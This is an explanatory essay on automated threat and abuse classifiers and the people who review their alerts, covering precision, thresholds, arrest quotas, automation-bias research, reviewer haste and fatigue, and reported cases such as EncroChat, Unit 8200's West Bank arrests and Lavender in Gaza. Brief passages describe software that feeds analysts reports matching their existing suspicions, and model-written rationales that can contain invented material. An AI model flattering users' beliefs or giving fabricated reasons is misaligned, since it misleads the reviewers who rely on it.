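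These results are substantial, but they don't show how much the model added to simpler methods. Computer Weekly reports that no other country used the Dutch software during the operation. Europol analysts searched for keywords instead. Britain's National Crime Agency, which had its own tools, said it had prevented 200 threats to life by July 2020, and Swedish police said they had averted ten planned murders. Investigators could therefore find many threats without the Dutch model, but the totals don't show which method worked best, because the countries had different numbers of EncroChat users and may have counted differently.

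Real threats were also probably far more common on EncroChat than on an ordinary messaging service, because many of its users discussed serious crimes. If one message in 1,000 was a real threat, the classifier from the 10-million-message example would have a precision of 47%, compared with 0.9% on the general stream. Police could also respond to a flag by warning the person in danger. An unnecessary warning is frightening but does much less damage than a wrongful arrest, so a low threshold can be justified.

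The signal words may be a weak point because the developers chose training sentences that contained them. A gang that used an unlisted code word might have escaped notice. Newer language models may depend less on such preparation. *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025) uses the open models Gemma, Mistral and Llama-2 to detect language about self-harm or harm to others, without earlier cleaning steps such as removing punctuation and hashtags.

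### What a better classifier changes

Moving the threshold trades misses for false alarms, but a better classifier can reduce one without increasing the other. OpenAI's new classifier for child sexual abuse images, released in November 2026 and offered free to vetted organisations, is a good example. It handles images, not text, so its results cannot show how well software recognises written threats.

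Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates from an evaluation of user-uploaded images. The new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool and find roughly the same number of abusive ones. Images it flagged were about twice as likely to show abuse, which is consistent with the drop in flags, since finding the same number of abusive images in 52 flags instead of 100 raises precision by a factor of 1.9.

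Companies that tried the classifier early reported results that are harder to compare. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The fal figure covers only high-confidence flags, where precision should be highest, and the invideo AI figure counts bans, which depend on the company's own rules.

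If the threshold did not change, an improvement of the same size would cut the alerts sent to the imaginary text service's ten reviewers on an ordinary day from 1,000 to 520. The same 70 real threats would be among them, so precision would rise from 7% to 13%. But under a strict capacity rule, the operator would lower the threshold until the queue was full again. If the 480 extra messages contained five real threats, reviewers would see 75 threats in all, and precision would fall back to 7.5%. Finding five more threats may be worth the extra reading, but innocent writers would hardly benefit from the better software.

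An average can also hide large differences in how well a threshold protects different groups of children. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, examined the figures that OpenAI published with the classifier. Its main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. In that test, it was therefore two and a half to four times as likely to miss abuse of a Black child.

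Lowering the threshold for all images would catch more of the missed ones, but it would also produce more false alarms and might leave much of the gap. Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the disparity and want it to investigate the causes. Other developers of these classifiers do not publish comparable figures, so nobody outside those companies can tell whether their tools do better. An operator who sees only the overall recall cannot tell which children a given threshold leaves unprotected.

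### A quota for names

A capacity rule limits how many alerts reviewers receive, while a quota sets how many suspects, referrals or arrests the system must produce. Staff can meet a quota by lowering the threshold or by confirming alerts more readily. A rule like OpenAI's, which is to tell police about imminent and credible risks, sets no quota.

Suppose an agency using the imaginary classifier must deliver 100 names a day, its reviewers make the same mistakes as before, and each confirmed message supplies one name. On an ordinary day, a threshold of about 0.91 would meet the quota, and the list would contain about 60 people who had made real threats and 40 innocent people.

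Then police break up a gang, and the number of real threats falls by half. At the old threshold, the agency would list only 70 people, 30 of them real threats. To get back to 100, it has to lower the threshold slightly, to about 0.89. The additional 30 people include only two real threats, so the list now contains about 68 innocent people and 32 real threats.

With a modest quota of 39 names, the agency could keep the threshold at 0.99 on an ordinary day, and 36 of the people named would be real threats. A target may even push a neglectful unit to read alerts it would otherwise have ignored. The danger comes when the target stays fixed while the number of real threats falls. The official who spoke to Human Rights Watch described an extreme case in Xinjiang, where arrest quotas led officials to detain people at random.

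### Lists and arrests in the West Bank

In March 2025, +972 Magazine, the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call and the Guardian published an investigation into Unit 8200, the Israeli army's surveillance and cyber warfare unit. It describes how demand for arrests can interact with automated searches of conversations. Most of its account of how the army uses its models comes from anonymous intelligence sources.

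According to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, the unit already used several small language models to classify intercepted material, transcribe and translate spoken Arabic into Hebrew, and make keyword searches more efficient. Two sources said these models helped the army find Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation or a desire to attack soldiers or settlers. One source described a model that identified people who used words indicating "troublemaking".

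The same source said the army had also used such models to try to predict which Palestinians were likely to throw stones during operations meant to "demonstrate presence". In these operations, soldiers enter a town or village and go from house to house, making arrests and intimidating residents.

A classifier could recognise anger at the occupation correctly every time and still produce a long list of people who intended no violence. The intelligence sources said the most pressing issue in the West Bank was the number of arrests the models made possible, not necessarily the models' accuracy.

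Translation was important because it let commanders read raw intelligence in Hebrew without knowing Arabic or relying on Unit 8200's language centres. If the number of translators had limited how much material commanders could use, the software loosened that limit, as hiring more reviewers would have. The sources said commanders could choose people to arrest from an ever-growing list of suspects in every Palestinian locality. They also said the models, together with large-scale surveillance, had made arrests significantly more frequent.

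One anonymous source said that sometimes the reason was simply a division commander who "wants 100 arrests per month in his area". This remark is the only evidence of a quota in the investigation. +972 Magazine does not cite a written order or say that anyone changed a threshold to reach the number.

A commander who wants more arrests may not need anyone to change a threshold. If the list is already much longer than the number of arrests wanted, the commander can take more names from it. The legal standard may do little to limit these arrests. Several sources said a vague suspicion was often enough for administrative detention, which allows Israel to hold Palestinians for six months at a time, without charge or trial, on undisclosed evidence.

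The investigation's main discovery was a much larger model, similar to ChatGPT, which Unit 8200 was building to answer questions about particular people. Three Israeli security sources confirmed its existence. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who said he led the project, had also described it in a public lecture in 2024. One source said the training data contained 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance. The Irish Examiner's *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*, a version of the Guardian's report, says the data included text messages as well as telephone calls.

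Much of this material had no intelligence value. A security source gave the example of someone phoning to say they were waiting outside a school, which was still valuable for teaching a model spoken Arabic. The large model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the army had begun to use it, so the arrests described in the investigation cannot be attributed to it.

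Some employees of the Israeli company AI21 Labs worked on the project as reservists. Its co-chief executive, Ori Goshen, told the reporters that large language models could help agencies generate lists of suspects for arrest, but considered the models' ability to combine scattered information more important. For instance, an officer could ask whether two people had ever met and get an immediate answer. Goshen warned, however, that the answers often make no sense and that relying on them blindly could lead to mistakes.

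The army did not answer the reporters' specific questions, citing the sensitivity of the information. A spokesperson said that professionals lead a "rigorous process" whenever the army uses technological tools, to ensure that intelligence is as accurate as possible. Such a process could remove mistranslations and mistaken identities from the lists. But if a commander wants 100 arrests in a month when there are good grounds for only 30, more accurate intelligence would not justify the other 70.

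## Why reviewers agree with the machine

A reviewer who opens an alert knows that software has already flagged the message, and that knowledge can change the reviewer's decision. The calculations so far leave out this effect because they treat reviewers' mistakes as independent of the software's output.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It produces errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong output, as when a reviewer confirms a flag on a song lyric. It also produces errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine did not point it out. For example, a reviewer might read only the highlighted lines of a long conversation and overlook a threat in code words three messages later.

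Reviewers can't be blamed for missing threats in messages that never reach them. The bias occurs when someone treats the absence of a flag as evidence of safety. For example, a school counsellor might close a case because the software found nothing in a pupil's account, even though two classmates had reported a threat.

The idea of automation bias comes from research on pilots and cockpit automation by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka in the 1990s. In one cockpit experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine shut it down, although the same pilots said in interviews that they would only have reduced its power to idle. Skitka and colleagues found that teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems the automation had missed. Making people accountable for their accuracy did reduce the bias. The balance between omission errors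 (missing problems the automation missed) and commission errors (following its wrong advice) varied a great deal. One aviation study found omission errors in 55% of cases and no commission errors, while two others found more commission than omission.

### Other reasons for agreeing

A reviewer who confirms a wrong flag isn't necessarily showing automation bias. Suppose the software flags "I'm going to finish him tonight" in a chat between people playing a fighting game, and the reviewer confirms it. Any of these could be the reason:

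| Reason | Definition | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Checking a system too little because it usually works | Approves the flag without opening the chat |
| Anchoring | Giving too much weight to the first piece of information | Sees a score of 0.95, reads the chat and lowers the estimate, but not far enough |
| Confirmation bias | Favouring information that fits an existing belief | Already distrusts the writer and takes the flag as proof |
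| Selective adherence | Following advice when it fits a stereotype about a group | Accepts the flag because of the writer's ethnicity, but would have questioned it for someone else |
| Justified deference | Following a tool because it has a better record on such cases | Knows the classifier usually reads gaming slang well, and is unlucky this time |

These causes overlap, and some researchers treat anchoring as a form of automation bias. The distinctions still matter for choosing a remedy. Hiding the score until the reviewer has read the chat should reduce anchoring, but it will not reduce stereotyping.

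Deference can be justified because people overlook things that software finds. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) had annotators label more than 10,000 pieces of text for what they revealed about the speaker, and an expert later rechecked a subset of disputed cases. In that subset, the labels the annotators had applied were nearly always right, with precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels. But they often missed about half of the cases where a label applied (recall of about 0.5). For example, a language model caught the label "vegetarian" that they had missed on an Italian remark meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" The annotators probably missed less in the undisputed cases. Even so, a reviewer who ignored every suggestion from the model would have repeated their mistakes.

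### The before-and-after test

Researchers can tell bias from justified deference only if they know what a person would have decided without the machine. They therefore record the person's judgement before and after showing the machine's output, and compare both judgements with the right answer.

| Own judgement | Machine's output | Final judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Harmful switch |
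| Wrong | Right | Right | Helpful switch |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person resists a machine error |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The person rejects useful advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | False confirmation: the machine's agreement reinforces a mistake |

The test compares harmful switches with helpful ones. If helpful switches are more common, following the machine improves decisions overall, but each harmful switch is still a mistake the person would probably not have made alone. False confirmations aren't counted as switches, so a count of switches understates the machine's influence.

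Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, ran this test with 28 pathology staff, more than half with over 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI's estimates on the screen. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing.

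In 67 of the 560 AI-supported assessments, participants followed the AI in changing a wrong answer to a right one (29 times) or a right answer to a wrong one (38 times). Switches from right to wrong made up about 7% of all AI-supported assessments. Time pressure didn't change that rate, but it made the errors larger.

By this count the AI did slightly more harm than good, yet the participants' estimates were closer to the truth with it than without it. This can happen because an estimate can improve from 60% to 50% without crossing the 25% line, while a small change near the line can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The excess of harmful switches is also weak evidence that the AI did more harm than good. If every switch had been equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as 38 to 29 would occur about one time in three.

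Some of the 67 changes might also have happened without the AI, because the two judgements were two weeks apart and people who repeat a hard visual estimate often give a different answer. The study had no comparison group that repeated the task unaided, so we cannot tell how many. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking for both judgements within a minute, but people may then stick to the answer they have just given.

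A slight tendency to agree with the machine does much more damage when most alerts are false. Of the 1,000 alerts in the earlier example, the ten reviewers would dismiss 7 real threats and about 883 harmless messages if they judged alone. If the flag then led them to reverse one dismissal in ten, they would recover about one real threat and wrongly confirm another 88 messages, and the share of confirmed cases that are real would fall from 58% to 32%. The change is worthwhile only if missing a threat is at least 126 times as bad as confirming a harmless message.

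Reviewers would do better than this if they could tell which dismissals were mistaken, and the test can show whether they can. But an organisation can't run the test on an ordinary queue, because reviewers know that every message there was flagged. It would have to mix in unflagged messages and hide which ones were flagged until reviewers had recorded a judgement. It would also need messages whose writers' intentions are known, and these are scarce.

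### Officials, soldiers and the public

Experiments on public officials have found less automation bias than the cockpit research suggests. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave participants predictions about teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence, telling some that the predictions came from an algorithm and others that they came from a human expert. They found no automation bias in this experiment or in a second one with 904 people. In the second, however, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference.

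The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. They may have been unusually careful because it took place shortly after a scandal over childcare benefits, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Comparing algorithms with experts can also miss excessive trust, since people who trust both too much will show no difference.

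In another experiment, 124 street-level police officers received advice from a mock algorithm. They did not follow it blindly either, but were inclined to trust advice that matched their own judgement. This is only partly reassuring, because an officer who already suspects someone may trust a flag on that person's messages and become more certain, even if the flag is wrong.

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After each answer, participants usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their minds. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with moderate knowledge and experience, and 16% among those with the most.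 One explanation is that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do.

These rates include both right and wrong advice, so they show how easily people were swayed, not how often they were misled. In the harder rounds, the picture hid one of the features needed to identify the aircraft, so following advice could be sensible.

In a later study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguished right advice from wrong. They gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 young people from the earlier survey who had some university education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the others in 9.0%. When only trials with wrong advice were counted and the results were adjusted for differences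 between the groups, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the others.

The cadets also switched more often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of trials) than when they read that testing was still under way (4.6%). The public sample barely distinguished between the two. Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't establish that, because the cadets also took the survey in 2025, three years after the others, and did better in the practice rounds, getting 77% of answers right compared with 52%.

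Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. The groups probably distrusted the AI less than that figure suggests. Only about half the trials offered correct advice, so 45% of all trials would be nearly every trial with correct advice, and the count seems to include people who already had the right answer and kept it.

Rejecting a machine's correct output can still be disastrous. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues recount that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. A reviewer who dismisses a correct flag on a planned attack makes the same kind of mistake.

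### Suggestions from language models

Sorting text into categories is closer to the reviewer's job than identifying aircraft. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 online workers to label excerpts from community conversations, including discussions of Covid vaccination in New York. Some worked unaided, and others saw labels suggested by a language model. The researchers treated a label as the group's decision if at least three of five workers chose it.

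In the New York material, groups that didn't see GPT-4's suggested labels chose 40% of them, while groups that saw them chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. All five workers agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels without help and on 38% when the screen had already highlighted them. Workers with suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident. They did about as well on basic comprehension questions as workers without suggestions, so the agreement doesn't seem to have come from people who had stopped reading.

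Many of the excerpts had several reasonable labels, so the experiment shows that the suggestions influenced the labels, but doesn't prove that they made the labels worse. Reviewers of threats face similar ambiguity because they often have to interpret whether a furious message expresses an intention. A suggested answer can influence people most when the text could support more than one.

The influence also made the model look better. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 when measured against the labels of unaided workers and 0.79 when measured against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions, although its own answers had not changed. A company that reports how many flags its reviewers confirmed is therefore partly measuring the influence of the flags. If five reviewers all saw the same flag, their judgments are not independent.

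Whether reviewers agree with a machine depends on how much effort a correction takes, as well as on how persuasive they find its answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work. Some reviewers may therefore doubt the machine's answer but accept it to avoid that work, which gives an organisation a reason to look at any rule that makes overriding the machine harder.

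Software can also influence intelligence analysts' judgement by choosing what they read. *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* (2023), a theoretical article, considers software that selects reports for each analyst based partly on what the analyst has clicked on before. An analyst who suspects a particular group will open reports about it and then receive more of them. Reports that contradict the suspicion may never appear, and the analyst may take their absence as a sign that no such evidence exists.

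The gap can extend to what an agency collects, because analysts help decide where it should look next. The article quotes an account of US intelligence before the 2003 invasion of Iraq that compares the work to turning over rocks in a field. If officials keep asking about the same few rocks, reports about them pile up, and whatever lies underneath looks like a bigger part of the problem than it is. The article reports no experiment, so it gives no estimate of how often this happens with AI.

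### When people overrule the score

The best evidence that staff can correct a machine comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016, software has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports and labelled some of the riskiest "mandatory", which means a screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the case. The county later discovered that the software had used some wrong data and displayed wrong scores.

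*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to find out whether screeners had followed the wrong scores. The data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the software's introduction. Screeners investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory, but 57% of those mislabelled as mandatory. They could not have known that the software was faulty, so they must have noticed something else about those cases.

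Screeners were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high, which are the ones that harm innocent people on a suspicion list. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those the software had underrated and around 30% of the rest. When the displayed score was too high, they showed a comparably clear pattern only in the top range. Even there, they investigated more than half of the wrongly scored reports, though some of those may have deserved it for other reasons.

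De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners could resist the software because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records, including information the software had misread. Another possible reason is that the screeners had learned to assess cases before the software existed. The researchers could not test these explanations separately because they were studying decisions staff had already made.

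Experts seem to resist automation bias better in other fields too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 studies of people using AI to analyse data. Nine found automation bias and four did not, and the bias was much weaker among experts doing their real tasks. This count gives small studies as much weight as large ones, but the finding about experts is a good reason not to assume that trained analysts behave like online workers.

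Expertise doesn't remove the influence, however. The pathology staff gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. Those with more experience and those who had been more confident working alone relied on it less. But participants who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so an analyst's confidence in a confirmed flag is poor evidence that the flag is right.

How well trained analysts can judge a flagged message therefore depends largely on what else they can see. An analyst who can read the whole conversation in its original language is in a similar position to the call screener with the family's records. Expertise helps much less when the reviewer has only a machine translation, as reportedly happened in the "good morning" arrest.

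Analysts who join after the software arrives may also lack practice in judging messages without it. People learn less from experience when they seldom find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster knows by the next day whether it rained, but an analyst who confirms a flag may never learn whether the writer meant what the message said. After ten years in the job, an analyst can be faster and more confident without being more accurate.

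### What a written rationale adds

Some language models give a written reason with a flag, such as "The writer names a target and says he will act tonight." This can help because the reviewer can check the reason against the message. If there is no target in the message, the reviewer can dismiss the flag with more confidence than if the screen showed only a score of 0.95.

The same sentence can also make a mistake more convincing. It gives reviewers an interpretation before they have formed their own, and it may leave out context, such as a joke two lines earlier. It may also be inaccurate. OpenAI warns that its safeguard models' reasoning can contain invented material.

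An experiment on medical self-diagnosis shows how easily someone can produce a plausible reason. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, gave 81 people short descriptions of symptoms and three possible diagnoses for each. The researchers had written a short explanation for every diagnosis. After participants chose, they heard what they took to be an AI's recommendation, with the matching explanation. They changed their answer in 45.7% of trials when the recommendation contradicted their choice, and in 1.2% when it agreed.

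The researchers did not score any diagnosis as correct, so the changes were not necessarily mistakes. Every recommendation came with a reason, so the experiment can't show how much the reasons added. But most participants had no medical records or training to rely on, and agreement made them more confident in their choice. A reviewer with one ambiguous message and a fluent paragraph about it may be in much the same position.

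Research on explanations more generally is contradictory. According to Ziadeh and Knoche, some studies found that people considered a recommendation for longer when they also saw evidence against it, while others found only that it added to their mental workload. Descriptions of a model's training data and known biases reduced automation bias in one study and had no effect in others. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that concluded that the most effective designs encourage people to verify the output themselves, and that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

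The studies with real professionals don't settle whether explanations help, either. The pathology staff made all 38 harmful switches with explanations on the screen, including marks on the cells the AI had detected. The call screeners had no explanations and still corrected many scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that showing the software's inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have led staff not to look at the original records.

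None of these experiments tested written rationales on real threats, so the effect of rationales on suspicion lists is unknown. The safer design is to let reviewers read the message and record a judgement before they see the rationale. The rationale can then draw attention to something they missed, such as a date or a reference to a weapon, without shaping their first reading. Reviewers could also ask the model for the best innocent explanation. If that explanation and the rationale both sound convincing, reviewers will need evidence from outside the message to choose between them.

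## Confirming text alerts under time pressure

Looking for evidence outside the message takes time and requires more reviewers. If every flag in the 10-million-message example goes to a reviewer, about 10,090 alerts arrive each day. Reading them at 20 seconds each takes 56 hours, or seven people working eight-hour shifts. Spending ten minutes on each to look for outside evidence takes 1,682 hours, or about 210 people.

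The costs differ just as much. Keierleber (2022), in *Meet the gatekeepers of students’ private lives*, reports that Gaggle, a US company that monitors pupils' messages for schools, paid most of its reviewers $10 an hour. At that wage, the short reviews would cost about $560 a day and the long ones about $16,800.

Moderators elsewhere work at a similar pace. A moderator for the dating app Bumble told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2023) that his target was 100 reports an hour, or one every 36 seconds. Some reports came from users and others from software. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) describes moderators in India who assess around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or about 19 seconds per item.

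A reviewer who averages 20 seconds per alert can still spend much longer on some of them. If 95 alerts in 100 are obviously harmless and the reviewer dismisses each of them in 10 seconds, the other five can have three and a half minutes each. A former Gaggle moderator told Keierleber that he welcomed trivial chatter because it gave him more time for the conversations that needed it. The Indian moderators, by contrast, often responded to their targets by putting the quickest items first, which the researchers found can leave harmful material online or lead to the removal of harmless posts.

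### What a reader can check

At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a reviewer can read 80 words in 20 seconds, with no time left to think about them.

| What the reviewer wants to know | In 20 seconds | In ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| What came before and after | A few lines on either side of the message | All of a short conversation, or part of a long one |
| How the writer usually talks | Only what the screen already summarises | A sample of older messages and any earlier alerts |
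| What the original language says | The translation, unless the reviewer knows the language | The original wording, if a colleague on the shift can read it |
| Whether the writer is joking | Obvious jokes | How friends replied, and whether the phrase is a lyric or a running joke |

Even with ten minutes, a reviewer can't tell who was holding the phone or whether the writer owns a weapon. Extra time also helps only if reviewers have access to more material, because reviewing a snippet takes much less than ten minutes. A Gaggle spokeswoman said the company's contractors saw only "small snippets of text", although former contractors described reading long chat logs.

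### What review achieves

If reviewers confirm 95% of the real threats and 10% of the harmless messages in a day's alerts, they pass on about 85 real threats and 1,000 harmless messages, which raises precision from 0.9% to about 8%. If haste leads them to confirm 50% of the harmless messages, they pass on the same number of real threats but 5,000 harmless messages, and precision falls below 2%.

An organisation can save time by having one team read every alert quickly and a second team spend ten minutes on each one the first confirms. If the first team wrongly confirms 10% of the harmless messages, the second receives about 1,085 alerts and needs 23 people. Together, the teams need 30 people instead of 210. If the second team makes mistakes at the same rates as the first, and independently of it, about 81 real threats and 100 harmless messages remain, a precision of 45%.

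This arrangement works much less well if the first team is careless. If that team passes on half the harmless messages, the second team needs 106 people, and precision after both readings is only 14%. Even these figures are optimistic, because the second reviewer sees the same ambiguous words and knows that a colleague has already found them worrying.

### Haste

Automation bias is a particular worry in a fast queue because a person who has no time to form an opinion can fall back on the one already on the screen. In the pathology experiment described earlier, Rosbach and colleagues put a 10-second countdown on half of the assessments. They measured how far participants moved from their own earlier estimate towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (complete adoption). The shift averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it.

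Harmful switches were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 assessments each, or about 7%. But in those cases, participants' estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues note that 38 cases may be too few to reveal a change in frequency, and that pathologists' time pressure usually comes from their caseload rather than a countdown.

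A reviewer either confirms a flag or dismisses it, so a confirmation has no direct equivalent of a larger error. The finding matters more where reviewers also grade how serious an alert is. A hurried reviewer might be no more likely than an unhurried one to confirm a flagged joke, but more likely to grade it as an imminent danger instead of a minor concern.

Time pressure increased participants' errors less when they had the AI's help. Working alone, they were off by an average of 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Relying on a machine under a deadline is reasonable if the machine is usually right. About half of the AI's detections in this experiment were highly accurate, but 99% of the flags in the example queue are wrong.

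Other experiments have found mixed effects of time pressure. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite one in which people with 25 seconds to decide rejected wrong AI predictions more often than people with 10 seconds. They also cite an earlier pathology study in which time pressure weakened false confirmation, where an AI's agreement reinforces a person's mistake. Rosbach and colleagues mention one study that found more dependence on automation under time limits and another that found less. The jump from 10% to 50% in the example therefore illustrates what haste could do, and an organisation would have to measure the real effect on its own staff.

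### Fatigue

People also become less attentive during a long watch. In experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948, participants spent two hours watching a pointer move around a clock face and reported when it made a double jump. They missed about one double jump in six during the first half-hour and about one in four during the second.

Reading messages is more varied than watching a pointer, so the decline may be slower. The Bumble moderator usually met his target but found the work draining, and said he had gone through 600 reports of abuse by the end of five hours. His account is good evidence that the work exhausted him, but it can't show whether his decisions got worse.

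An organisation could look for fatigue by comparing decisions made early and late in a shift, provided the alerts arrive in random order. A rise in dismissals would then suggest that the reviewers are tired. If reviewers start with the highest-scoring alerts, dismissals should rise even when nobody is tired, because the later alerts are less likely to be real.

### False alarms and rare threats

The *cry-wolf effect* is the tendency to stop responding to an alarm that has often been false. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, found that most participants responded to about the same share of alarms as they expected to be true. A reviewer who did the same in the example queue would take about one alert in 112 seriously. Some scepticism is correct there because nearly every alert is false, but it becomes dangerous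 when the reviewer stops reading closely enough to notice a true one.

Rare targets are easy to miss even when no machine has raised a false alarm. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on baggage screening. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did, a difference known as the *low-prevalence effect*. People who almost always answer "no" tend to stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence to answer "yes".

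The effect also appears with text. In *Hacking the Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave participants 300 emails to handle in a simulated office job. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages, and an attack was most likely to succeed when attacks were rarest.

Some of these misses may happen because people press the wrong button. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that the low-prevalence effect largely disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, but later experiments found that people still missed some kinds of rare target. An "undo" button is therefore an improvement that is easy to add, but it is unlikely to solve the whole problem.

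Time pressure and the rarity of real threats can push reviewers towards opposite mistakes. A reviewer who expects nearly every alert to be false will tend to dismiss a doubtful message. A hurried reviewer will tend to do whatever is easiest or safest, which may mean confirming the alert if managers punish missed threats, or dismissing it if a dismissal takes one click and a confirmation requires a written report. The next table applies three sets of assumed error rates to the same 10,090 alerts.

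| Reviewers | Real threats confirmed | Harmless messages confirmed | Precision | Real threats dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (confirm 95% of real threats, 10% of harmless messages) | 85 | 1,000 | 8% | 5 |
| Hurried, and inclined to confirm (95%, 50%) | 85 | 5,000 | 1.7% | 5 |
| Used to false alarms, and inclined to dismiss (60%, 2%) | 54 | 200 | 21% | 36 |

More time should help reviewers who are rushed, but reviewers who have stopped expecting real threats may still dismiss alerts. A manager could find out which problem a team has by changing the time allowed and, separately, using planted test items to change the share of threats among the alerts.

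### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known account of 20-second review comes from the war in Gaza, where a wrong confirmation could lead to an air strike on someone's home. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024) relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They described software, also called Lavender, that used surveillance data to score almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software rated people rather than single messages, but their communication patterns were part of the evidence.

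The developers trained the software on information about known members, and it then looked for people with the same characteristics. At its peak it had marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior. In earlier wars, the army had reserved strikes on people's homes for senior commanders, and officers went through a long process to establish each commander's role, address and whereabouts. They could do this for a few dozen commanders, but not for tens of thousands of junior members.

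About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that 90% belonged to Hamas. The army then approved general use of Lavender's lists. Officers no longer had to find out why the software had marked someone or look at the underlying intelligence.

One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., spent about 20 seconds on each person and dealt with dozens a day. The only required identity check was whether the person was a man, since the army assumed that the armed groups had no women. B. described the human contribution as no more than a stamp of approval.

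That check could not catch the mistakes the officers considered typical. B. said most errors occurred because a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Lavender also sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who happened to share a militant's name and nickname. If 10% of the people marked were errors and, say, one in ten of those errors was a woman, removing the women would have lowered the error rate only to 9.1%.

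The check was so short partly because the list was long, but also because the army had decided that officers needed to check very little. Reviewing 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes 26 eight-hour shifts. Ten minutes each would take about 771 shifts, or a month's work for 26 people. If B. handled fewer than 90 people a day, the identity checks took less than half an hour a day. Officers did have other tasks, including estimating how many civilians a strike would kill, and even ten minutes may not be enough to establish who is carrying a phone.

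If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The true share may have been higher, because the sample tested Lavender as the army was using it at the time. B. said superiors constantly demanded more targets, and the army attacked people with lower scores on days when there weren't enough high-scoring people. When the army used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, more police officers and civil defence workers appeared on the list.

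Some officers defended the method. One argued that in a war there is no time to investigate every junior militant, and accepted that some strikes would hit the wrong people. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, since grief and anger can distort a decision at least as badly as haste. But a sample can show only that about one person in ten was listed by mistake, not which one. The sources also said the army allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, so a strike on a correctly identified militant could still kill many civilians.

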